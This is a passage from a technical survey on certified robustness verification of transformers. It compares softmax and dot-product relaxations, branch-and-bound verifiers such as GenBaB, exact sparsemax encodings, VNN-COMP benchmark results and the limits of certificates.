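The right-hand side is convex. At the centre of the two-score example, the chords add up to 4, so the lower bound is $1.73/4 = 0.43$. The upper bound there is 0.57.

A convex solver can use these curved bounds directly, but bound propagation requires linear bounds, so it uses tangent planes. Wei and colleagues take the tangent at the centre of the score ranges, which makes this another fixed formula. An optimiser could tune the point of tangency, as Fastened CROWN does for sigmoid. The advantage over the decomposition is that the verifier linearises once, after composing the curved bounds, rather than at every step.

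The curved upper bound is provably at least as tight as the one obtained from an exponential and a reciprocal. For the lower bound, this is proven only for two scores, and there are exceptions with more.

The gain from the log-sum-exp bounds varied widely across trained networks. On a medium-sized attention network for MNIST, with pixel changes of up to 5/256, the decomposition verified 30.0% of 500 images and the best log-sum-exp version verified 71.6%. On a transformer for SST, the log-sum-exp bounds added at most 2.2 percentage points at each of eight perturbation sizes, and nothing at the two smallest.

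### GaLileo and its soundness

GaLileo, the method of Zhang, Shen and colleagues, bounds the softmax in one step, without an intermediate curved bound. A weight rises with its own score and falls with every other, so it is smallest at one known corner of the score box (the set of all combinations of scores within their limits). The lower plane is exact at that corner. Its slope along each score is the smaller of the softmax's slope at the corner and the slope of the chord along that edge of the box. The upper plane is built in the same way from the corner where the weight is largest. This too is a fixed formula and involves no search.

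On the two-score example it beats both alternatives:

| Bounds on one weight | At the centre | Over the whole box |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Exponential, sum, reciprocal, product | 0.37 to 0.88 | 0.21 to 1.38 |
| Log-sum-exp, tangent planes | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.20 to 0.82 |
| GaLileo | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

However, the printed formula is not sound for every box. The following counterexample does not come from a published source. Let $s_1$ lie in $[0, 1]$ and $s_2$ in $[-1, 0]$. The first weight is smallest when both scores are 0, where it equals 0.5. Raising $s_1$ to 1 or lowering $s_2$ to −1 alone adds 0.231. GaLileo's lower plane adds both amounts and reaches 0.962 at $s_1 = 1$, $s_2 = -1$. The true weight there is 0.881, because the curve flattens and the second change adds less than the first. A more conservative formula in the same paper, for any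 function monotonic in each input, gives 0.893, which is also too high.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues compared GaLileo with CROWN-BaF on models with three to twelve layers. They reported that GaLileo's average certified radii were 0 to 9% larger on three-layer SST models and 13 to 33% larger on three-layer Yelp models. On six-layer Yelp models they were 1.45 to 2.9 times as large, at about the same running time. Some of that advantage could come from planes that cut through the softmax. The implementation may use a different formula from the printed one, but Rezazadeh and Davoodi note that the code is not public. Until someone establishes which formula was used, the radii are weak evidence about how much precision a sound softmax bound can add.

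### Exact minimisation over the score box

The margin depends on a weighted sum of the attention weights $a_j$, so a verifier does not need a bound on each weight. When backward propagation reaches the softmax with coefficients $c_1, \dots, c_n$, Rezazadeh and Davoodi's Vertex-Softmax method computes the exact minimum of $\sum_j c_j a_j$ over the score box.

With $y_j = e^{s_j}$, the quantity to minimise is

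$$\frac{\sum_j c_j y_j}{\sum_j y_j},$$

the average of the coefficients with weights $y_j$. Now vary one $y_i$ and hold the rest fixed. If $c_i$ is below the average of the other coefficients, giving it more weight always lowers the total average; if it is above, more weight always raises it. The direction does not depend on $y_i$ itself, so moving $y_i$ to one end of its range never makes the result worse. Doing this for each score in turn shows that some corner, or vertex, of the box attains the minimum.

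A box with $n$ scores has $2^n$ vertices, but almost all of them can be ruled out. Let $\rho$ be the minimum. At the vertex that attains it, every score with $c_j < \rho$ is at its upper limit and every score with $c_j > \rho$ is at its lower limit. So if the scores are sorted by increasing $c_j$, those at their upper limits come first. Since $\rho$ is not known in advance, the method tries every cut-off, which gives $n + 1$ candidates. For 32 tokens, that is 33 instead of more than four billion. Running totals make each candidate quick to evaluate, so the sorting determines the overall running time of $O(n \log n)$.

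For example, take coefficients 1, 2 and 6, and let each exponential lie in $[1, 3]$:

| Scores at their upper limit | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| None | 9/3 = 3 |
| First | 11/5 = 2.2 |
| First and second | 15/7 = 2.14 |
| All | 27/9 = 3 |

The exact minimum is 2.14. Bounding the weights separately puts each one in $[1/7, 3/5]$, and using the lower limit for all three gives a lower bound of 1.29. Adding the constraint that the weights sum to 1 raises this bound to 1.97, so most of the error in this example comes from omitting that constraint.

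Vertex-Softmax solves one sub-problem exactly and fits neither of the two usual categories. Its answer depends on the property being verified, as a tuned bound does, but it needs no iterative search. It returns a single number, whereas a relaxation gives a linear function that the verifier can carry back to the input. The coefficients must be fixed numbers, but in attention they come from the uncertain values. The verifier therefore first replaces each coefficient with a lower bound, which is sound because attention weights are never negative.

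### Precision and time against CROWN and α-CROWN

Rezazadeh and Davoodi built the solver into a verifier called Vertex-CROWN and tested it on small image classifiers with one attention layer. On a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s using 16 image patches, CROWN verified 20.3% of the correctly classified images and Vertex-CROWN verified 77.8% at $\epsilon = 0.03$. With all ten digits, CROWN verified 0.1% and Vertex-CROWN 1.2% at the same radius.

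They also compared it with α-CROWN, which tunes relaxations throughout the network. The table shows the share of queries verified on small synthetic attention blocks and on a trained multi-head block with a residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output. The times are per query for α-CROWN and Vertex-CROWN.

| Model | $\epsilon$ | CROWN | α-CROWN | Vertex-CROWN | Times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
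| 4 tokens, width 16 | 0.03 | not given | 74.2% | 74.2% | 1.66 s, 0.04 s |
| 4 tokens, width 16 | 0.05 | 12.5% | 50.0% | 62.5% | 1.54 s, 0.03 s |
| 4 tokens, width 32 | 0.03 | 8.3% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 1.75 s, 0.04 s |
| 6 tokens, width 16 | 0.03 | not given | 58.3% | 59.1% | 1.68 s, 0.04 s |
| Residual block | 0.03 | 31.3% | 41.0% | 33.7% | 3.73 s, 0.07 s |
| Residual block | 0.05 | 0.0% | 6.7% | 16.3% | 3.67 s, 0.07 s |

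Vertex-CROWN matches or beats α-CROWN in five of the six settings and is about 40 to 50 times faster. The second and third rows have only 24 queries each, so 62.5% and 50.0% correspond to 15 and 12 proofs. In the one setting where α-CROWN does better, the average lower bound on the margin is −0.46 with α-CROWN and −2.63 with Vertex-CROWN. Tuning can apparently reduce errors outside the softmax, which an exact softmax solver does not address.

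The speed advantage disappears when a ReLU network follows the attention layer, as it does in a real transformer, because the verifier then has to bound that network as well. The combined method, which keeps the better of the CROWN and Vertex-CROWN bounds, took 1.13 seconds per image, compared with 0.11 for CROWN. Sorting and testing the candidates took about 0.0002 of those 1.13 seconds. On Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) at $\epsilon = 0.02$, the combined method raised the share of test images verified from 5.6% to 14.0%, for a model that classifies 70.8% correctly.

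### The error left after an exact softmax

For a given score box, an exact solver makes it possible to measure how much precision a softmax relaxation loses. Rezazadeh and Davoodi did this for the log-sum-exp bounds on synthetic attention problems with 4 to 128 tokens. With 4 tokens, the average gap between the certified margin and the smallest margin an attack could find was 0.525 with the log-sum-exp bounds and 0.456 with the exact minimum. With 128 tokens, the gaps were 0.677 and 0.543. Removing the softmax relaxation thus closed 13 to 20% of the gap. The rest comes from loose score and value bounds, relations that the score box discards, and any worse inputs that the attack missed.

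A breakdown on very small instances supports the same conclusion. With one row of attention weights, replacing the log-sum-exp bounds with the exact minimum raised the margin's lower bound by 0.048, but left a gap of 0.205 to the estimated true minimum. Bounding the values separately from the weights caused 0.157 of that gap, and treating the scores as independent caused the other 0.048. The estimate comes from a dense grid of inputs, so these figures are diagnostics rather than proofs.

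The much larger gains over plain CROWN are consistent with this. CROWN's softmax bounds are far looser than the log-sum-exp bounds when the score ranges are wide, so an exact solver can recover more precision.

### Softmax bounds and tuned planes on the same queries

Only one published test compares better softmax bounds with tuned dot-product planes on the same transformer. This is Liu and colleagues' small test on a three-layer SST model, in which tuning the planes gained 0.46%. They used the same sentences, word positions, norm and radius for every method. For each query they computed

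$$1 + \frac{m - m_{\text{base}}}{|m_{\text{base}}|},$$

where $m$ is the method's lower bound on the margin and $m_{\text{base}}$ is CROWN-BaF's. They then averaged this ratio over the queries:

| Softmax bounds | Dot-product planes | Average gain over CROWN-BaF |
|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | Fixed | 1.182% |
| Decomposition | Tuned (o-BuFFeT) | 0.463% |
| Log-sum-exp | Tuned (o-BuFFeT) | 1.610% |

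Replacing one fixed softmax formula with another gained about two and a half times as much as 100 steps of tuning the planes. The separate gains add up to 1.645%, which is close to the combined gain, so the two methods mostly reduce different errors. For a verifier with little time per query, replacing the softmax formula is the better first change on this model because it needs no search.

The test measures how much error each replacement removes, and neither replacement is the best possible, so the result doesn't show that the softmax causes two and a half times as much error as the dot products. In particular, 100 steps from CROWN-BaF's planes may be too few for the search to converge. The comparison also leaves out errors that neither method addresses, such as those from treating a query and a key as independent.

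All three gains are also small. A bound of −1 that improves by 1.61% becomes −0.984, which is still a false alarm. The average can hide a lot of variation because each gain is divided by the size of the baseline bound. A rise from −0.1 to 0.1 counts as 200%, but one from 5 to 5.2 counts as 4%. Liu and colleagues don't report the number of queries or how many changed from a false alarm to a proof.

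The result could be quite different at another radius, because the softmax decomposition loosens very quickly as score ranges widen. On Rezazadeh and Davoodi's 0-or-1 classifier with 16 patches, Vertex-CROWN's average margin bound was higher than CROWN's by 2.6 at $\epsilon = 0.02$, by 10.7 at 0.03 and by 72.4 at 0.05. Liu and colleagues tested only one radius and do not state its value, so their ranking of the two improvements may not hold where score ranges are much wider, as they can be in deeper models.

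## What does branching add, and what size of transformer can be verified?

The methods described so far compute one relaxation for the whole input region, and if the lower bound is negative, the query remains undecided. Branch and bound splits such a query into smaller cases and bounds each one separately. In each case, some value inside the network has a narrower range, so the relaxations built on that range are tighter. If every case has a positive lower bound, the property holds on the whole region.

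### Splitting a query into cases

GenBaB, the branching verifier of Shi and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Bound the margin over the whole region with tuned relaxations, and stop if the bound is positive.
2. Otherwise, choose a value $v$ inside the network and a point $p$ in its interval.
3. Create one case with $v \le p$ and another with $v \ge p$. In each, rebuild the relaxations of the operations that use $v$, and bound the margin again.
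4. Discard the cases with a positive bound and return the others to the pool. Repeat from step 2 until the pool is empty or time runs out.

A graphics processor can bound many cases at once. Each case has narrower ranges, so branching also overcomes the convex relaxation barrier.

Rebuilding the relaxations after a split is not always enough. Take the earlier example $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - 0.75x$ with $z = 1.5x + 0.5$ and $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, whose true minimum is 0.25, and split it at $z = 0$. When $z \ge 0$, the ReLU outputs $z$, so $f(x) = 0.75x + 0.5$ with no relaxation error. But the minimum of this line over $[-1, 1]$ is −0.25, at $x = -1$, where $z = -1$. This input violates $z \ge 0$, so the verifier also has to use that condition to exclude it.

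β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this with a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable number $\beta \ge 0$. Since $z$ is not negative in this case, subtracting $\beta z$ can only lower the expression, so the result is still a sound lower bound:

$$f(x) \;\ge\; 0.75x + 0.5 - \beta(1.5x + 0.5) = (0.75 - 1.5\beta)\,x + 0.5 - 0.5\beta.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the terms in $x$ cancel and the bound is 0.25, the exact minimum. In the other case, the ReLU outputs 0 and $z$ is not positive, so the verifier adds $\beta z$ instead. This raises the bound from −0.75 to 0.25, again with $\beta = 0.5$. Both bounds are now positive, which proves the property.

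For a split at any other point $p$, the term is $\beta(z - p)$. It changes only one coefficient and one constant in the backward pass, so it adds little computation. The optimiser tunes the multipliers together with the slopes, and it can stop at any time because every $\beta \ge 0$ gives a sound bound.

This procedure is complete for ReLU networks. Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, the network is linear in each case, and the best multipliers give the exact minimum. With $n$ unstable neurons there are up to $2^n$ cases, so the method is practical only if most of them are resolved before every unstable neuron has been split.

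### Splitting the factors of a product

Splitting a ReLU's input interval at 0 makes its relaxation exact on both sides, but no number of splits makes the relaxation of a product exact. The mean gap between a product and its bounding plane is a quarter of the product of the two interval widths, so splitting one factor's interval in the middle halves the gap. Reducing the gap for one product by a factor of 16 therefore takes four rounds of splitting, which create 16 cases.

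In attention, though, one split can tighten the bounds on many products. Each query entry multiplies the matching key entry of every token, so splitting one query entry in a 32-token sentence tightens the bounds on 32 products. GenBaB therefore chooses which value to split, rather than which operation, and counts the effect on every operation that uses it.

Branching can also remove errors that tuning cannot. Suppose again that a query entry $q$ and a key entry $k$ both equal $x$, with $x$ in $[-1, 1]$. Their product is never negative, but every mixture of the lower planes gives a bound of −1.

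- Split $q$ at 0 and leave the interval of $k$ unchanged. For $q$ in $[0, 1]$, the lower planes are $-q$ and $q + k - 1$. Giving the second a weight of one third produces $(k - q - 1)/3$, which equals −1/3 because $q = k$. The other half gives the same bound.
- Split $k$ at 0 too. Now the best mixture gives 0 in all four cases, which is exact.

Real queries and keys are usually different functions of the embedding, so more splits may be necessary.

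### How GenBaB chooses a split

For a ReLU, the right place to split is 0. Splitting the range $[-1, 2]$ at its midpoint, 0.5, would leave the ReLU unstable on $[-1, 0.5]$. Smooth functions have no obvious split point, so Shi and colleagues choose the point $p$ that minimises the total area between the upper and lower relaxations on the two sides.

Solving this problem during verification would take too long, so GenBaB solves it in advance for a grid of intervals between −5 and 5 and stores the answers in a lookup table. The grid spacing is 0.01 for operations with one input and 0.1 for those with two. During verification, GenBaB looks up the nearest stored interval, and it splits in the middle if the table has no valid entry. The table takes 4 MB for a one-input operation and 800 MB for multiplication. Building the tables for a vision transformer took about 12 minutes, but this is done only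 once per model.

Multiplication alone does not need the table, because the midpoint is always the best place to split. Splitting one factor at a fraction $t$ of its interval leaves $t^2 + (1-t)^2$ of the original volume between the planes, which is smallest at $t = 1/2$ (this calculation is not from the paper). The table matters for curved functions such as the exponential, and for values that feed several operations.

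Choosing which value to split is harder, because a network has thousands of candidates and bounding both cases for each would be far too slow. GenBaB instead estimates the result of each split. It rebuilds only the relaxations that directly use the candidate value, which gives a bound on the margin in terms of that value. It then replaces the value with linear bounds in the input, saved from the first pass, which lets it skip the layers in between.

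This estimate can make a large difference to how many images are verified. On a four-layer CIFAR-10 network with sine activations, tuned bounds alone verified 4 of 100 hard images. Branching with midpoint splits and a score adapted from ReLU networks verified 9. Switching to the new score raised the count to 56, and adding the lookup table raised it to 60.

### Results on vision transformers

Shi and colleagues trained four small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 using adversarial training. They allowed every colour value to change by up to 1/255, and discarded images that plain CROWN could verify or for which an attack found a counterexample. Each remaining image had a time limit of 300 seconds on one graphics processor. The table gives the number of images verified.

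| Method | 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 layer, 6 heads | 2 layers, 3 heads | 2 layers, 6 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepT | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tuned bounds, no branching | 1 | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Branching on ReLUs only | 47 | 70 | 63 | 55 |
| GenBaB, branching on any value | 49 | 72 | 65 | 56 |
| Images without a known counterexample | 67 | 92 | 72 | 69 |

Across the four models, tuning alone verified 22 of 300 images and GenBaB verified 242. The 58 images that GenBaB did not verify either have an adversarial example that the attack missed, or are robust but too hard to prove so in five minutes.

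These images were selected because plain CROWN fails on them, so the first figure shows only how often tuning succeeds in such cases. Tuning looks much better on an unfiltered set. On three single-layer attention networks for MNIST, with pixel changes of up to 0.02, tuned bounds verified 444, 388 and 176 of 500 images, from the smallest network to the largest. Branching raised these numbers to 450, 455 and 232. Attacks showed that at most 482 images could be verified on the largest network, so even with branching, less than half of these were verified. On that network, the log-sum-exp softmax bounds verified 206 images without branching, 30 more than the tuned bounds.

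### Are tighter dot-product bounds worth the computation?

On the vision transformers, almost all of the gain from branching comes from splitting ReLUs. Also allowing splits on products, exponentials and other operations added only 7 images to the 235 verified with ReLU splits alone.

This is surprising because a transformer contains many more products than ReLUs. To save time, GenBaB does not recompute the intervals of other values after a split, so splitting a ReLU does not change the rectangles used to compute the product planes. For more than 200 of these images, then, the products' errors were small enough for a proof once splitting had removed the ReLUs' errors. The small perturbation probably helps, since the products' gaps shrink faster than the ReLUs' as $\epsilon$ falls. Products should therefore matter more at larger radii, and also in deeper models, where errors accumulate.

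GenBaB bounds every case with tunable planes, so the experiment does not show that tuned planes are useless. No published test compares fixed and tuned planes inside the same branching verifier.

On text models, tuning the planes with o-BuFFeT took 33 to 97 times as long as using the fixed planes of CROWN-BaF. In that time, a verifier could bound 33 to 97 cases with fixed planes, enough to split five or six times along every branch. As a rough estimate, tuning from scratch would therefore have to save about five or six levels of splitting to make up for the extra time. The threshold may be lower, because a new case can start from the settings tuned for its parent. Tighter bounds do sometimes save time overall, as Shmuel and Katz found when they added joint relaxations to a branching verifier for ReLU networks.

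### Exact verification with sparsemax

Exact verification takes the most computation. In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) searched for the smallest perturbation that changes a transformer's prediction, which gives the true robustness radius instead of a lower bound. To make this possible, they replaced softmax with sparsemax, a piecewise-linear function whose outputs are also non-negative and sum to 1.

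Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold from every score and sets negative results to 0. It chooses the threshold so that the resulting weights add up to 1. For example, scores of 0.5 and 0 have a threshold of −0.25 and become weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Scores of 2 and 0 become weights of 1 and 0, where softmax would give 0.88 and 0.12.

The encoding turns each step into constraints for a mixed-integer solver, which handles variables restricted to whole numbers alongside continuous ones:

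1. A square table of variables, each 0 or 1, sorts the scores.
2. Another 0-or-1 variable for each score records whether its weight is positive.
3. Linear and quadratic constraints compute the threshold and the weights.
4. Further quadratic constraints represent the products of queries with keys and of weights with values.

The sorting step alone needs $n^2$ integer variables for each token's $n$ scores, or $n^3$ per attention head. With 32 tokens, each head needs 32,768 of these variables, and the solver's search can grow exponentially with their number. Solvers for problems with products of variables typically use branch and bound on McCormick's planes, so the exact method relies on the same relaxation as the approximate ones.

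Two heuristics made the search about ten times faster. The first computes intervals for the sparsemax weights that are usually about a tenth as wide as $[0, 1]$. The second searches the ball in thin shells from the centre outward, since counterexamples usually lie close to the original input.

Liao and colleagues applied the method to lane departure warning, where a network predicts from recent driving data whether a car is about to leave its lane. The transformers were generally more accurate than ordinary ReLU networks of similar size but tended to be less robust. Loose bounds could explain such a difference in robustness if the comparison used certified radii, but these radii are exact. Liao and colleagues call their approach an interim solution. It applies only to models that use sparsemax, which they report perform about as well as those with softmax.

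### How large are the transformers that can be verified?

Verification researchers compare their tools in an annual competition on shared benchmarks and hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines tuned bounds, β-CROWN's multipliers and GenBaB.

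The competition's vision-transformer benchmark has two CIFAR-10 models with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. One has two layers, cuts each image into 4 patches and classifies about 60% of images correctly. The other has three layers, uses 16 patches and classifies about 62% correctly. Like GenBaB's own tests, the benchmark uses a perturbation of 1/255 and excludes easy images. With a limit of 100 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties, and the next three tools proved 111, 70 and 63.

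A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200. Nobody has confirmed this result, and the benchmark is poorly suited to checking it. The organisers count a proof as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which an attack could find one. ACT gave 10 wrong answers on other benchmarks.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. In the same competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of a ReLU image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of the properties allowed only a few pixels to change. Another benchmark contains image generators, some of them vision transformers, with 500,000 to 68 million parameters but only five uncertain inputs. Two tools settled 20 of its 21 queries. Transformers become hard to verify when many inputs vary and the uncertainty passes through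 several attention layers.

The largest text models in the tests of tuned planes had six layers and a hidden size of 512. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* describes output checks on a smaller pretrained model, BERT-tiny (two layers, 4.4 million parameters, inputs of 8 tokens), and a larger one, GPT-2 (12 layers, 124 million parameters). The method cannot differentiate all 50,257 of GPT-2's next-token scores, so it builds its zonotope for only some of them. The GPT-2 results are not proofs if they came from the method's practical version, which only estimates its errors from samples.

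Deployed language models are far larger than the competition's transformers. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers and 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many. With GPT-3's width of 12,288 and input of 2,048 tokens, a full attention layer computes about 26 billion products for the scores, even though each token attends only to itself and earlier ones. The 32-token models of 2020 computed 262,144. Many current models accept much longer inputs, and the number of products grows with the square of the length.

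### What does a certificate cover?

A certificate covers one input, one radius and one property of the exact function the verifier analysed. Its practical value depends on which inputs lie within that radius and whether the deployed program computes the same function.

For images, the ball contains many real inputs. Changing each of 3,072 colour values by at most one brightness level gives up to $3^{3072}$ different images, all nearly indistinguishable to a person. For text, a small ball in embedding space may contain only the original word, because the vocabulary is finite. A certificate for that ball then covers no actual replacement. On the three-layer Yelp model of 2020, the average certified radius was 0.072, while the nearest harmful word was at a distance of 1.09.

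One remedy is to build the region from real text. For the competition benchmark safeNLP, Casadio and colleagues generated rewordings of each sentence that keep its meaning, converted them into vectors with a language model, and took the smallest box containing all the vectors. A verifier tries to prove that a classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. Ladner and colleagues report that the two best tools settled all 1,080 queries, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662. But the classifier has only about 4,000 parameters, and the proof does not cover the language model that produces the vectors. A new rewording may also fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

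Most text experiments also let only one or two words change. If only one word can be replaced, running the model on every word in the vocabulary is simpler and gives an exact answer. Verification becomes valuable when many positions change together and there are too many combinations to test. DeepT's certificates against synonym attacks cover such cases, and the vision-transformer tests let every pixel change.

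A more basic limitation is the need to change the architecture. Liao and colleagues leave out the division in layer normalisation, as do CROWN-BaF and its successors on text. The competition's transformers use batch normalisation, which is linear after training and so needs no relaxation. None of these certificates carries over to a model with standard layer normalisation, but a developer who needs a certificate can deploy the modified model, which was almost as accurate in the 2020 test on Yelp. GenBaB's vision transformers may have kept the division, because Shi and colleagues list squares and square roots among the models' operations. If so, branching can handle standard normalisation at least on models with one or two layers.

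Rounding errors and programming mistakes can invalidate a proof even when the mathematics is right. In the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, either a false proof or an invalid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one, NeuralSAT gave 94 and Agate gave 955, which Agate's developer attributes to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second and gave no incorrect answers.

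Rounding makes some of these disputes hard to settle. The organisers check each counterexample by running the network in a fixed software environment, which also rounds. If an output violates the property only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, they accept the counterexample but do not use it to refute another tool's proof. Some verifiers account for rounding in their own bounds, including DeepPoly and, on ordinary processors, the third-placed tool PyRAT.

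Benchmarks with known answers can expose a verifier's mistakes. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find, and 8 of NeuralSAT's incorrect answers were on this benchmark. A stronger safeguard is for the verifier to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal for the competition.
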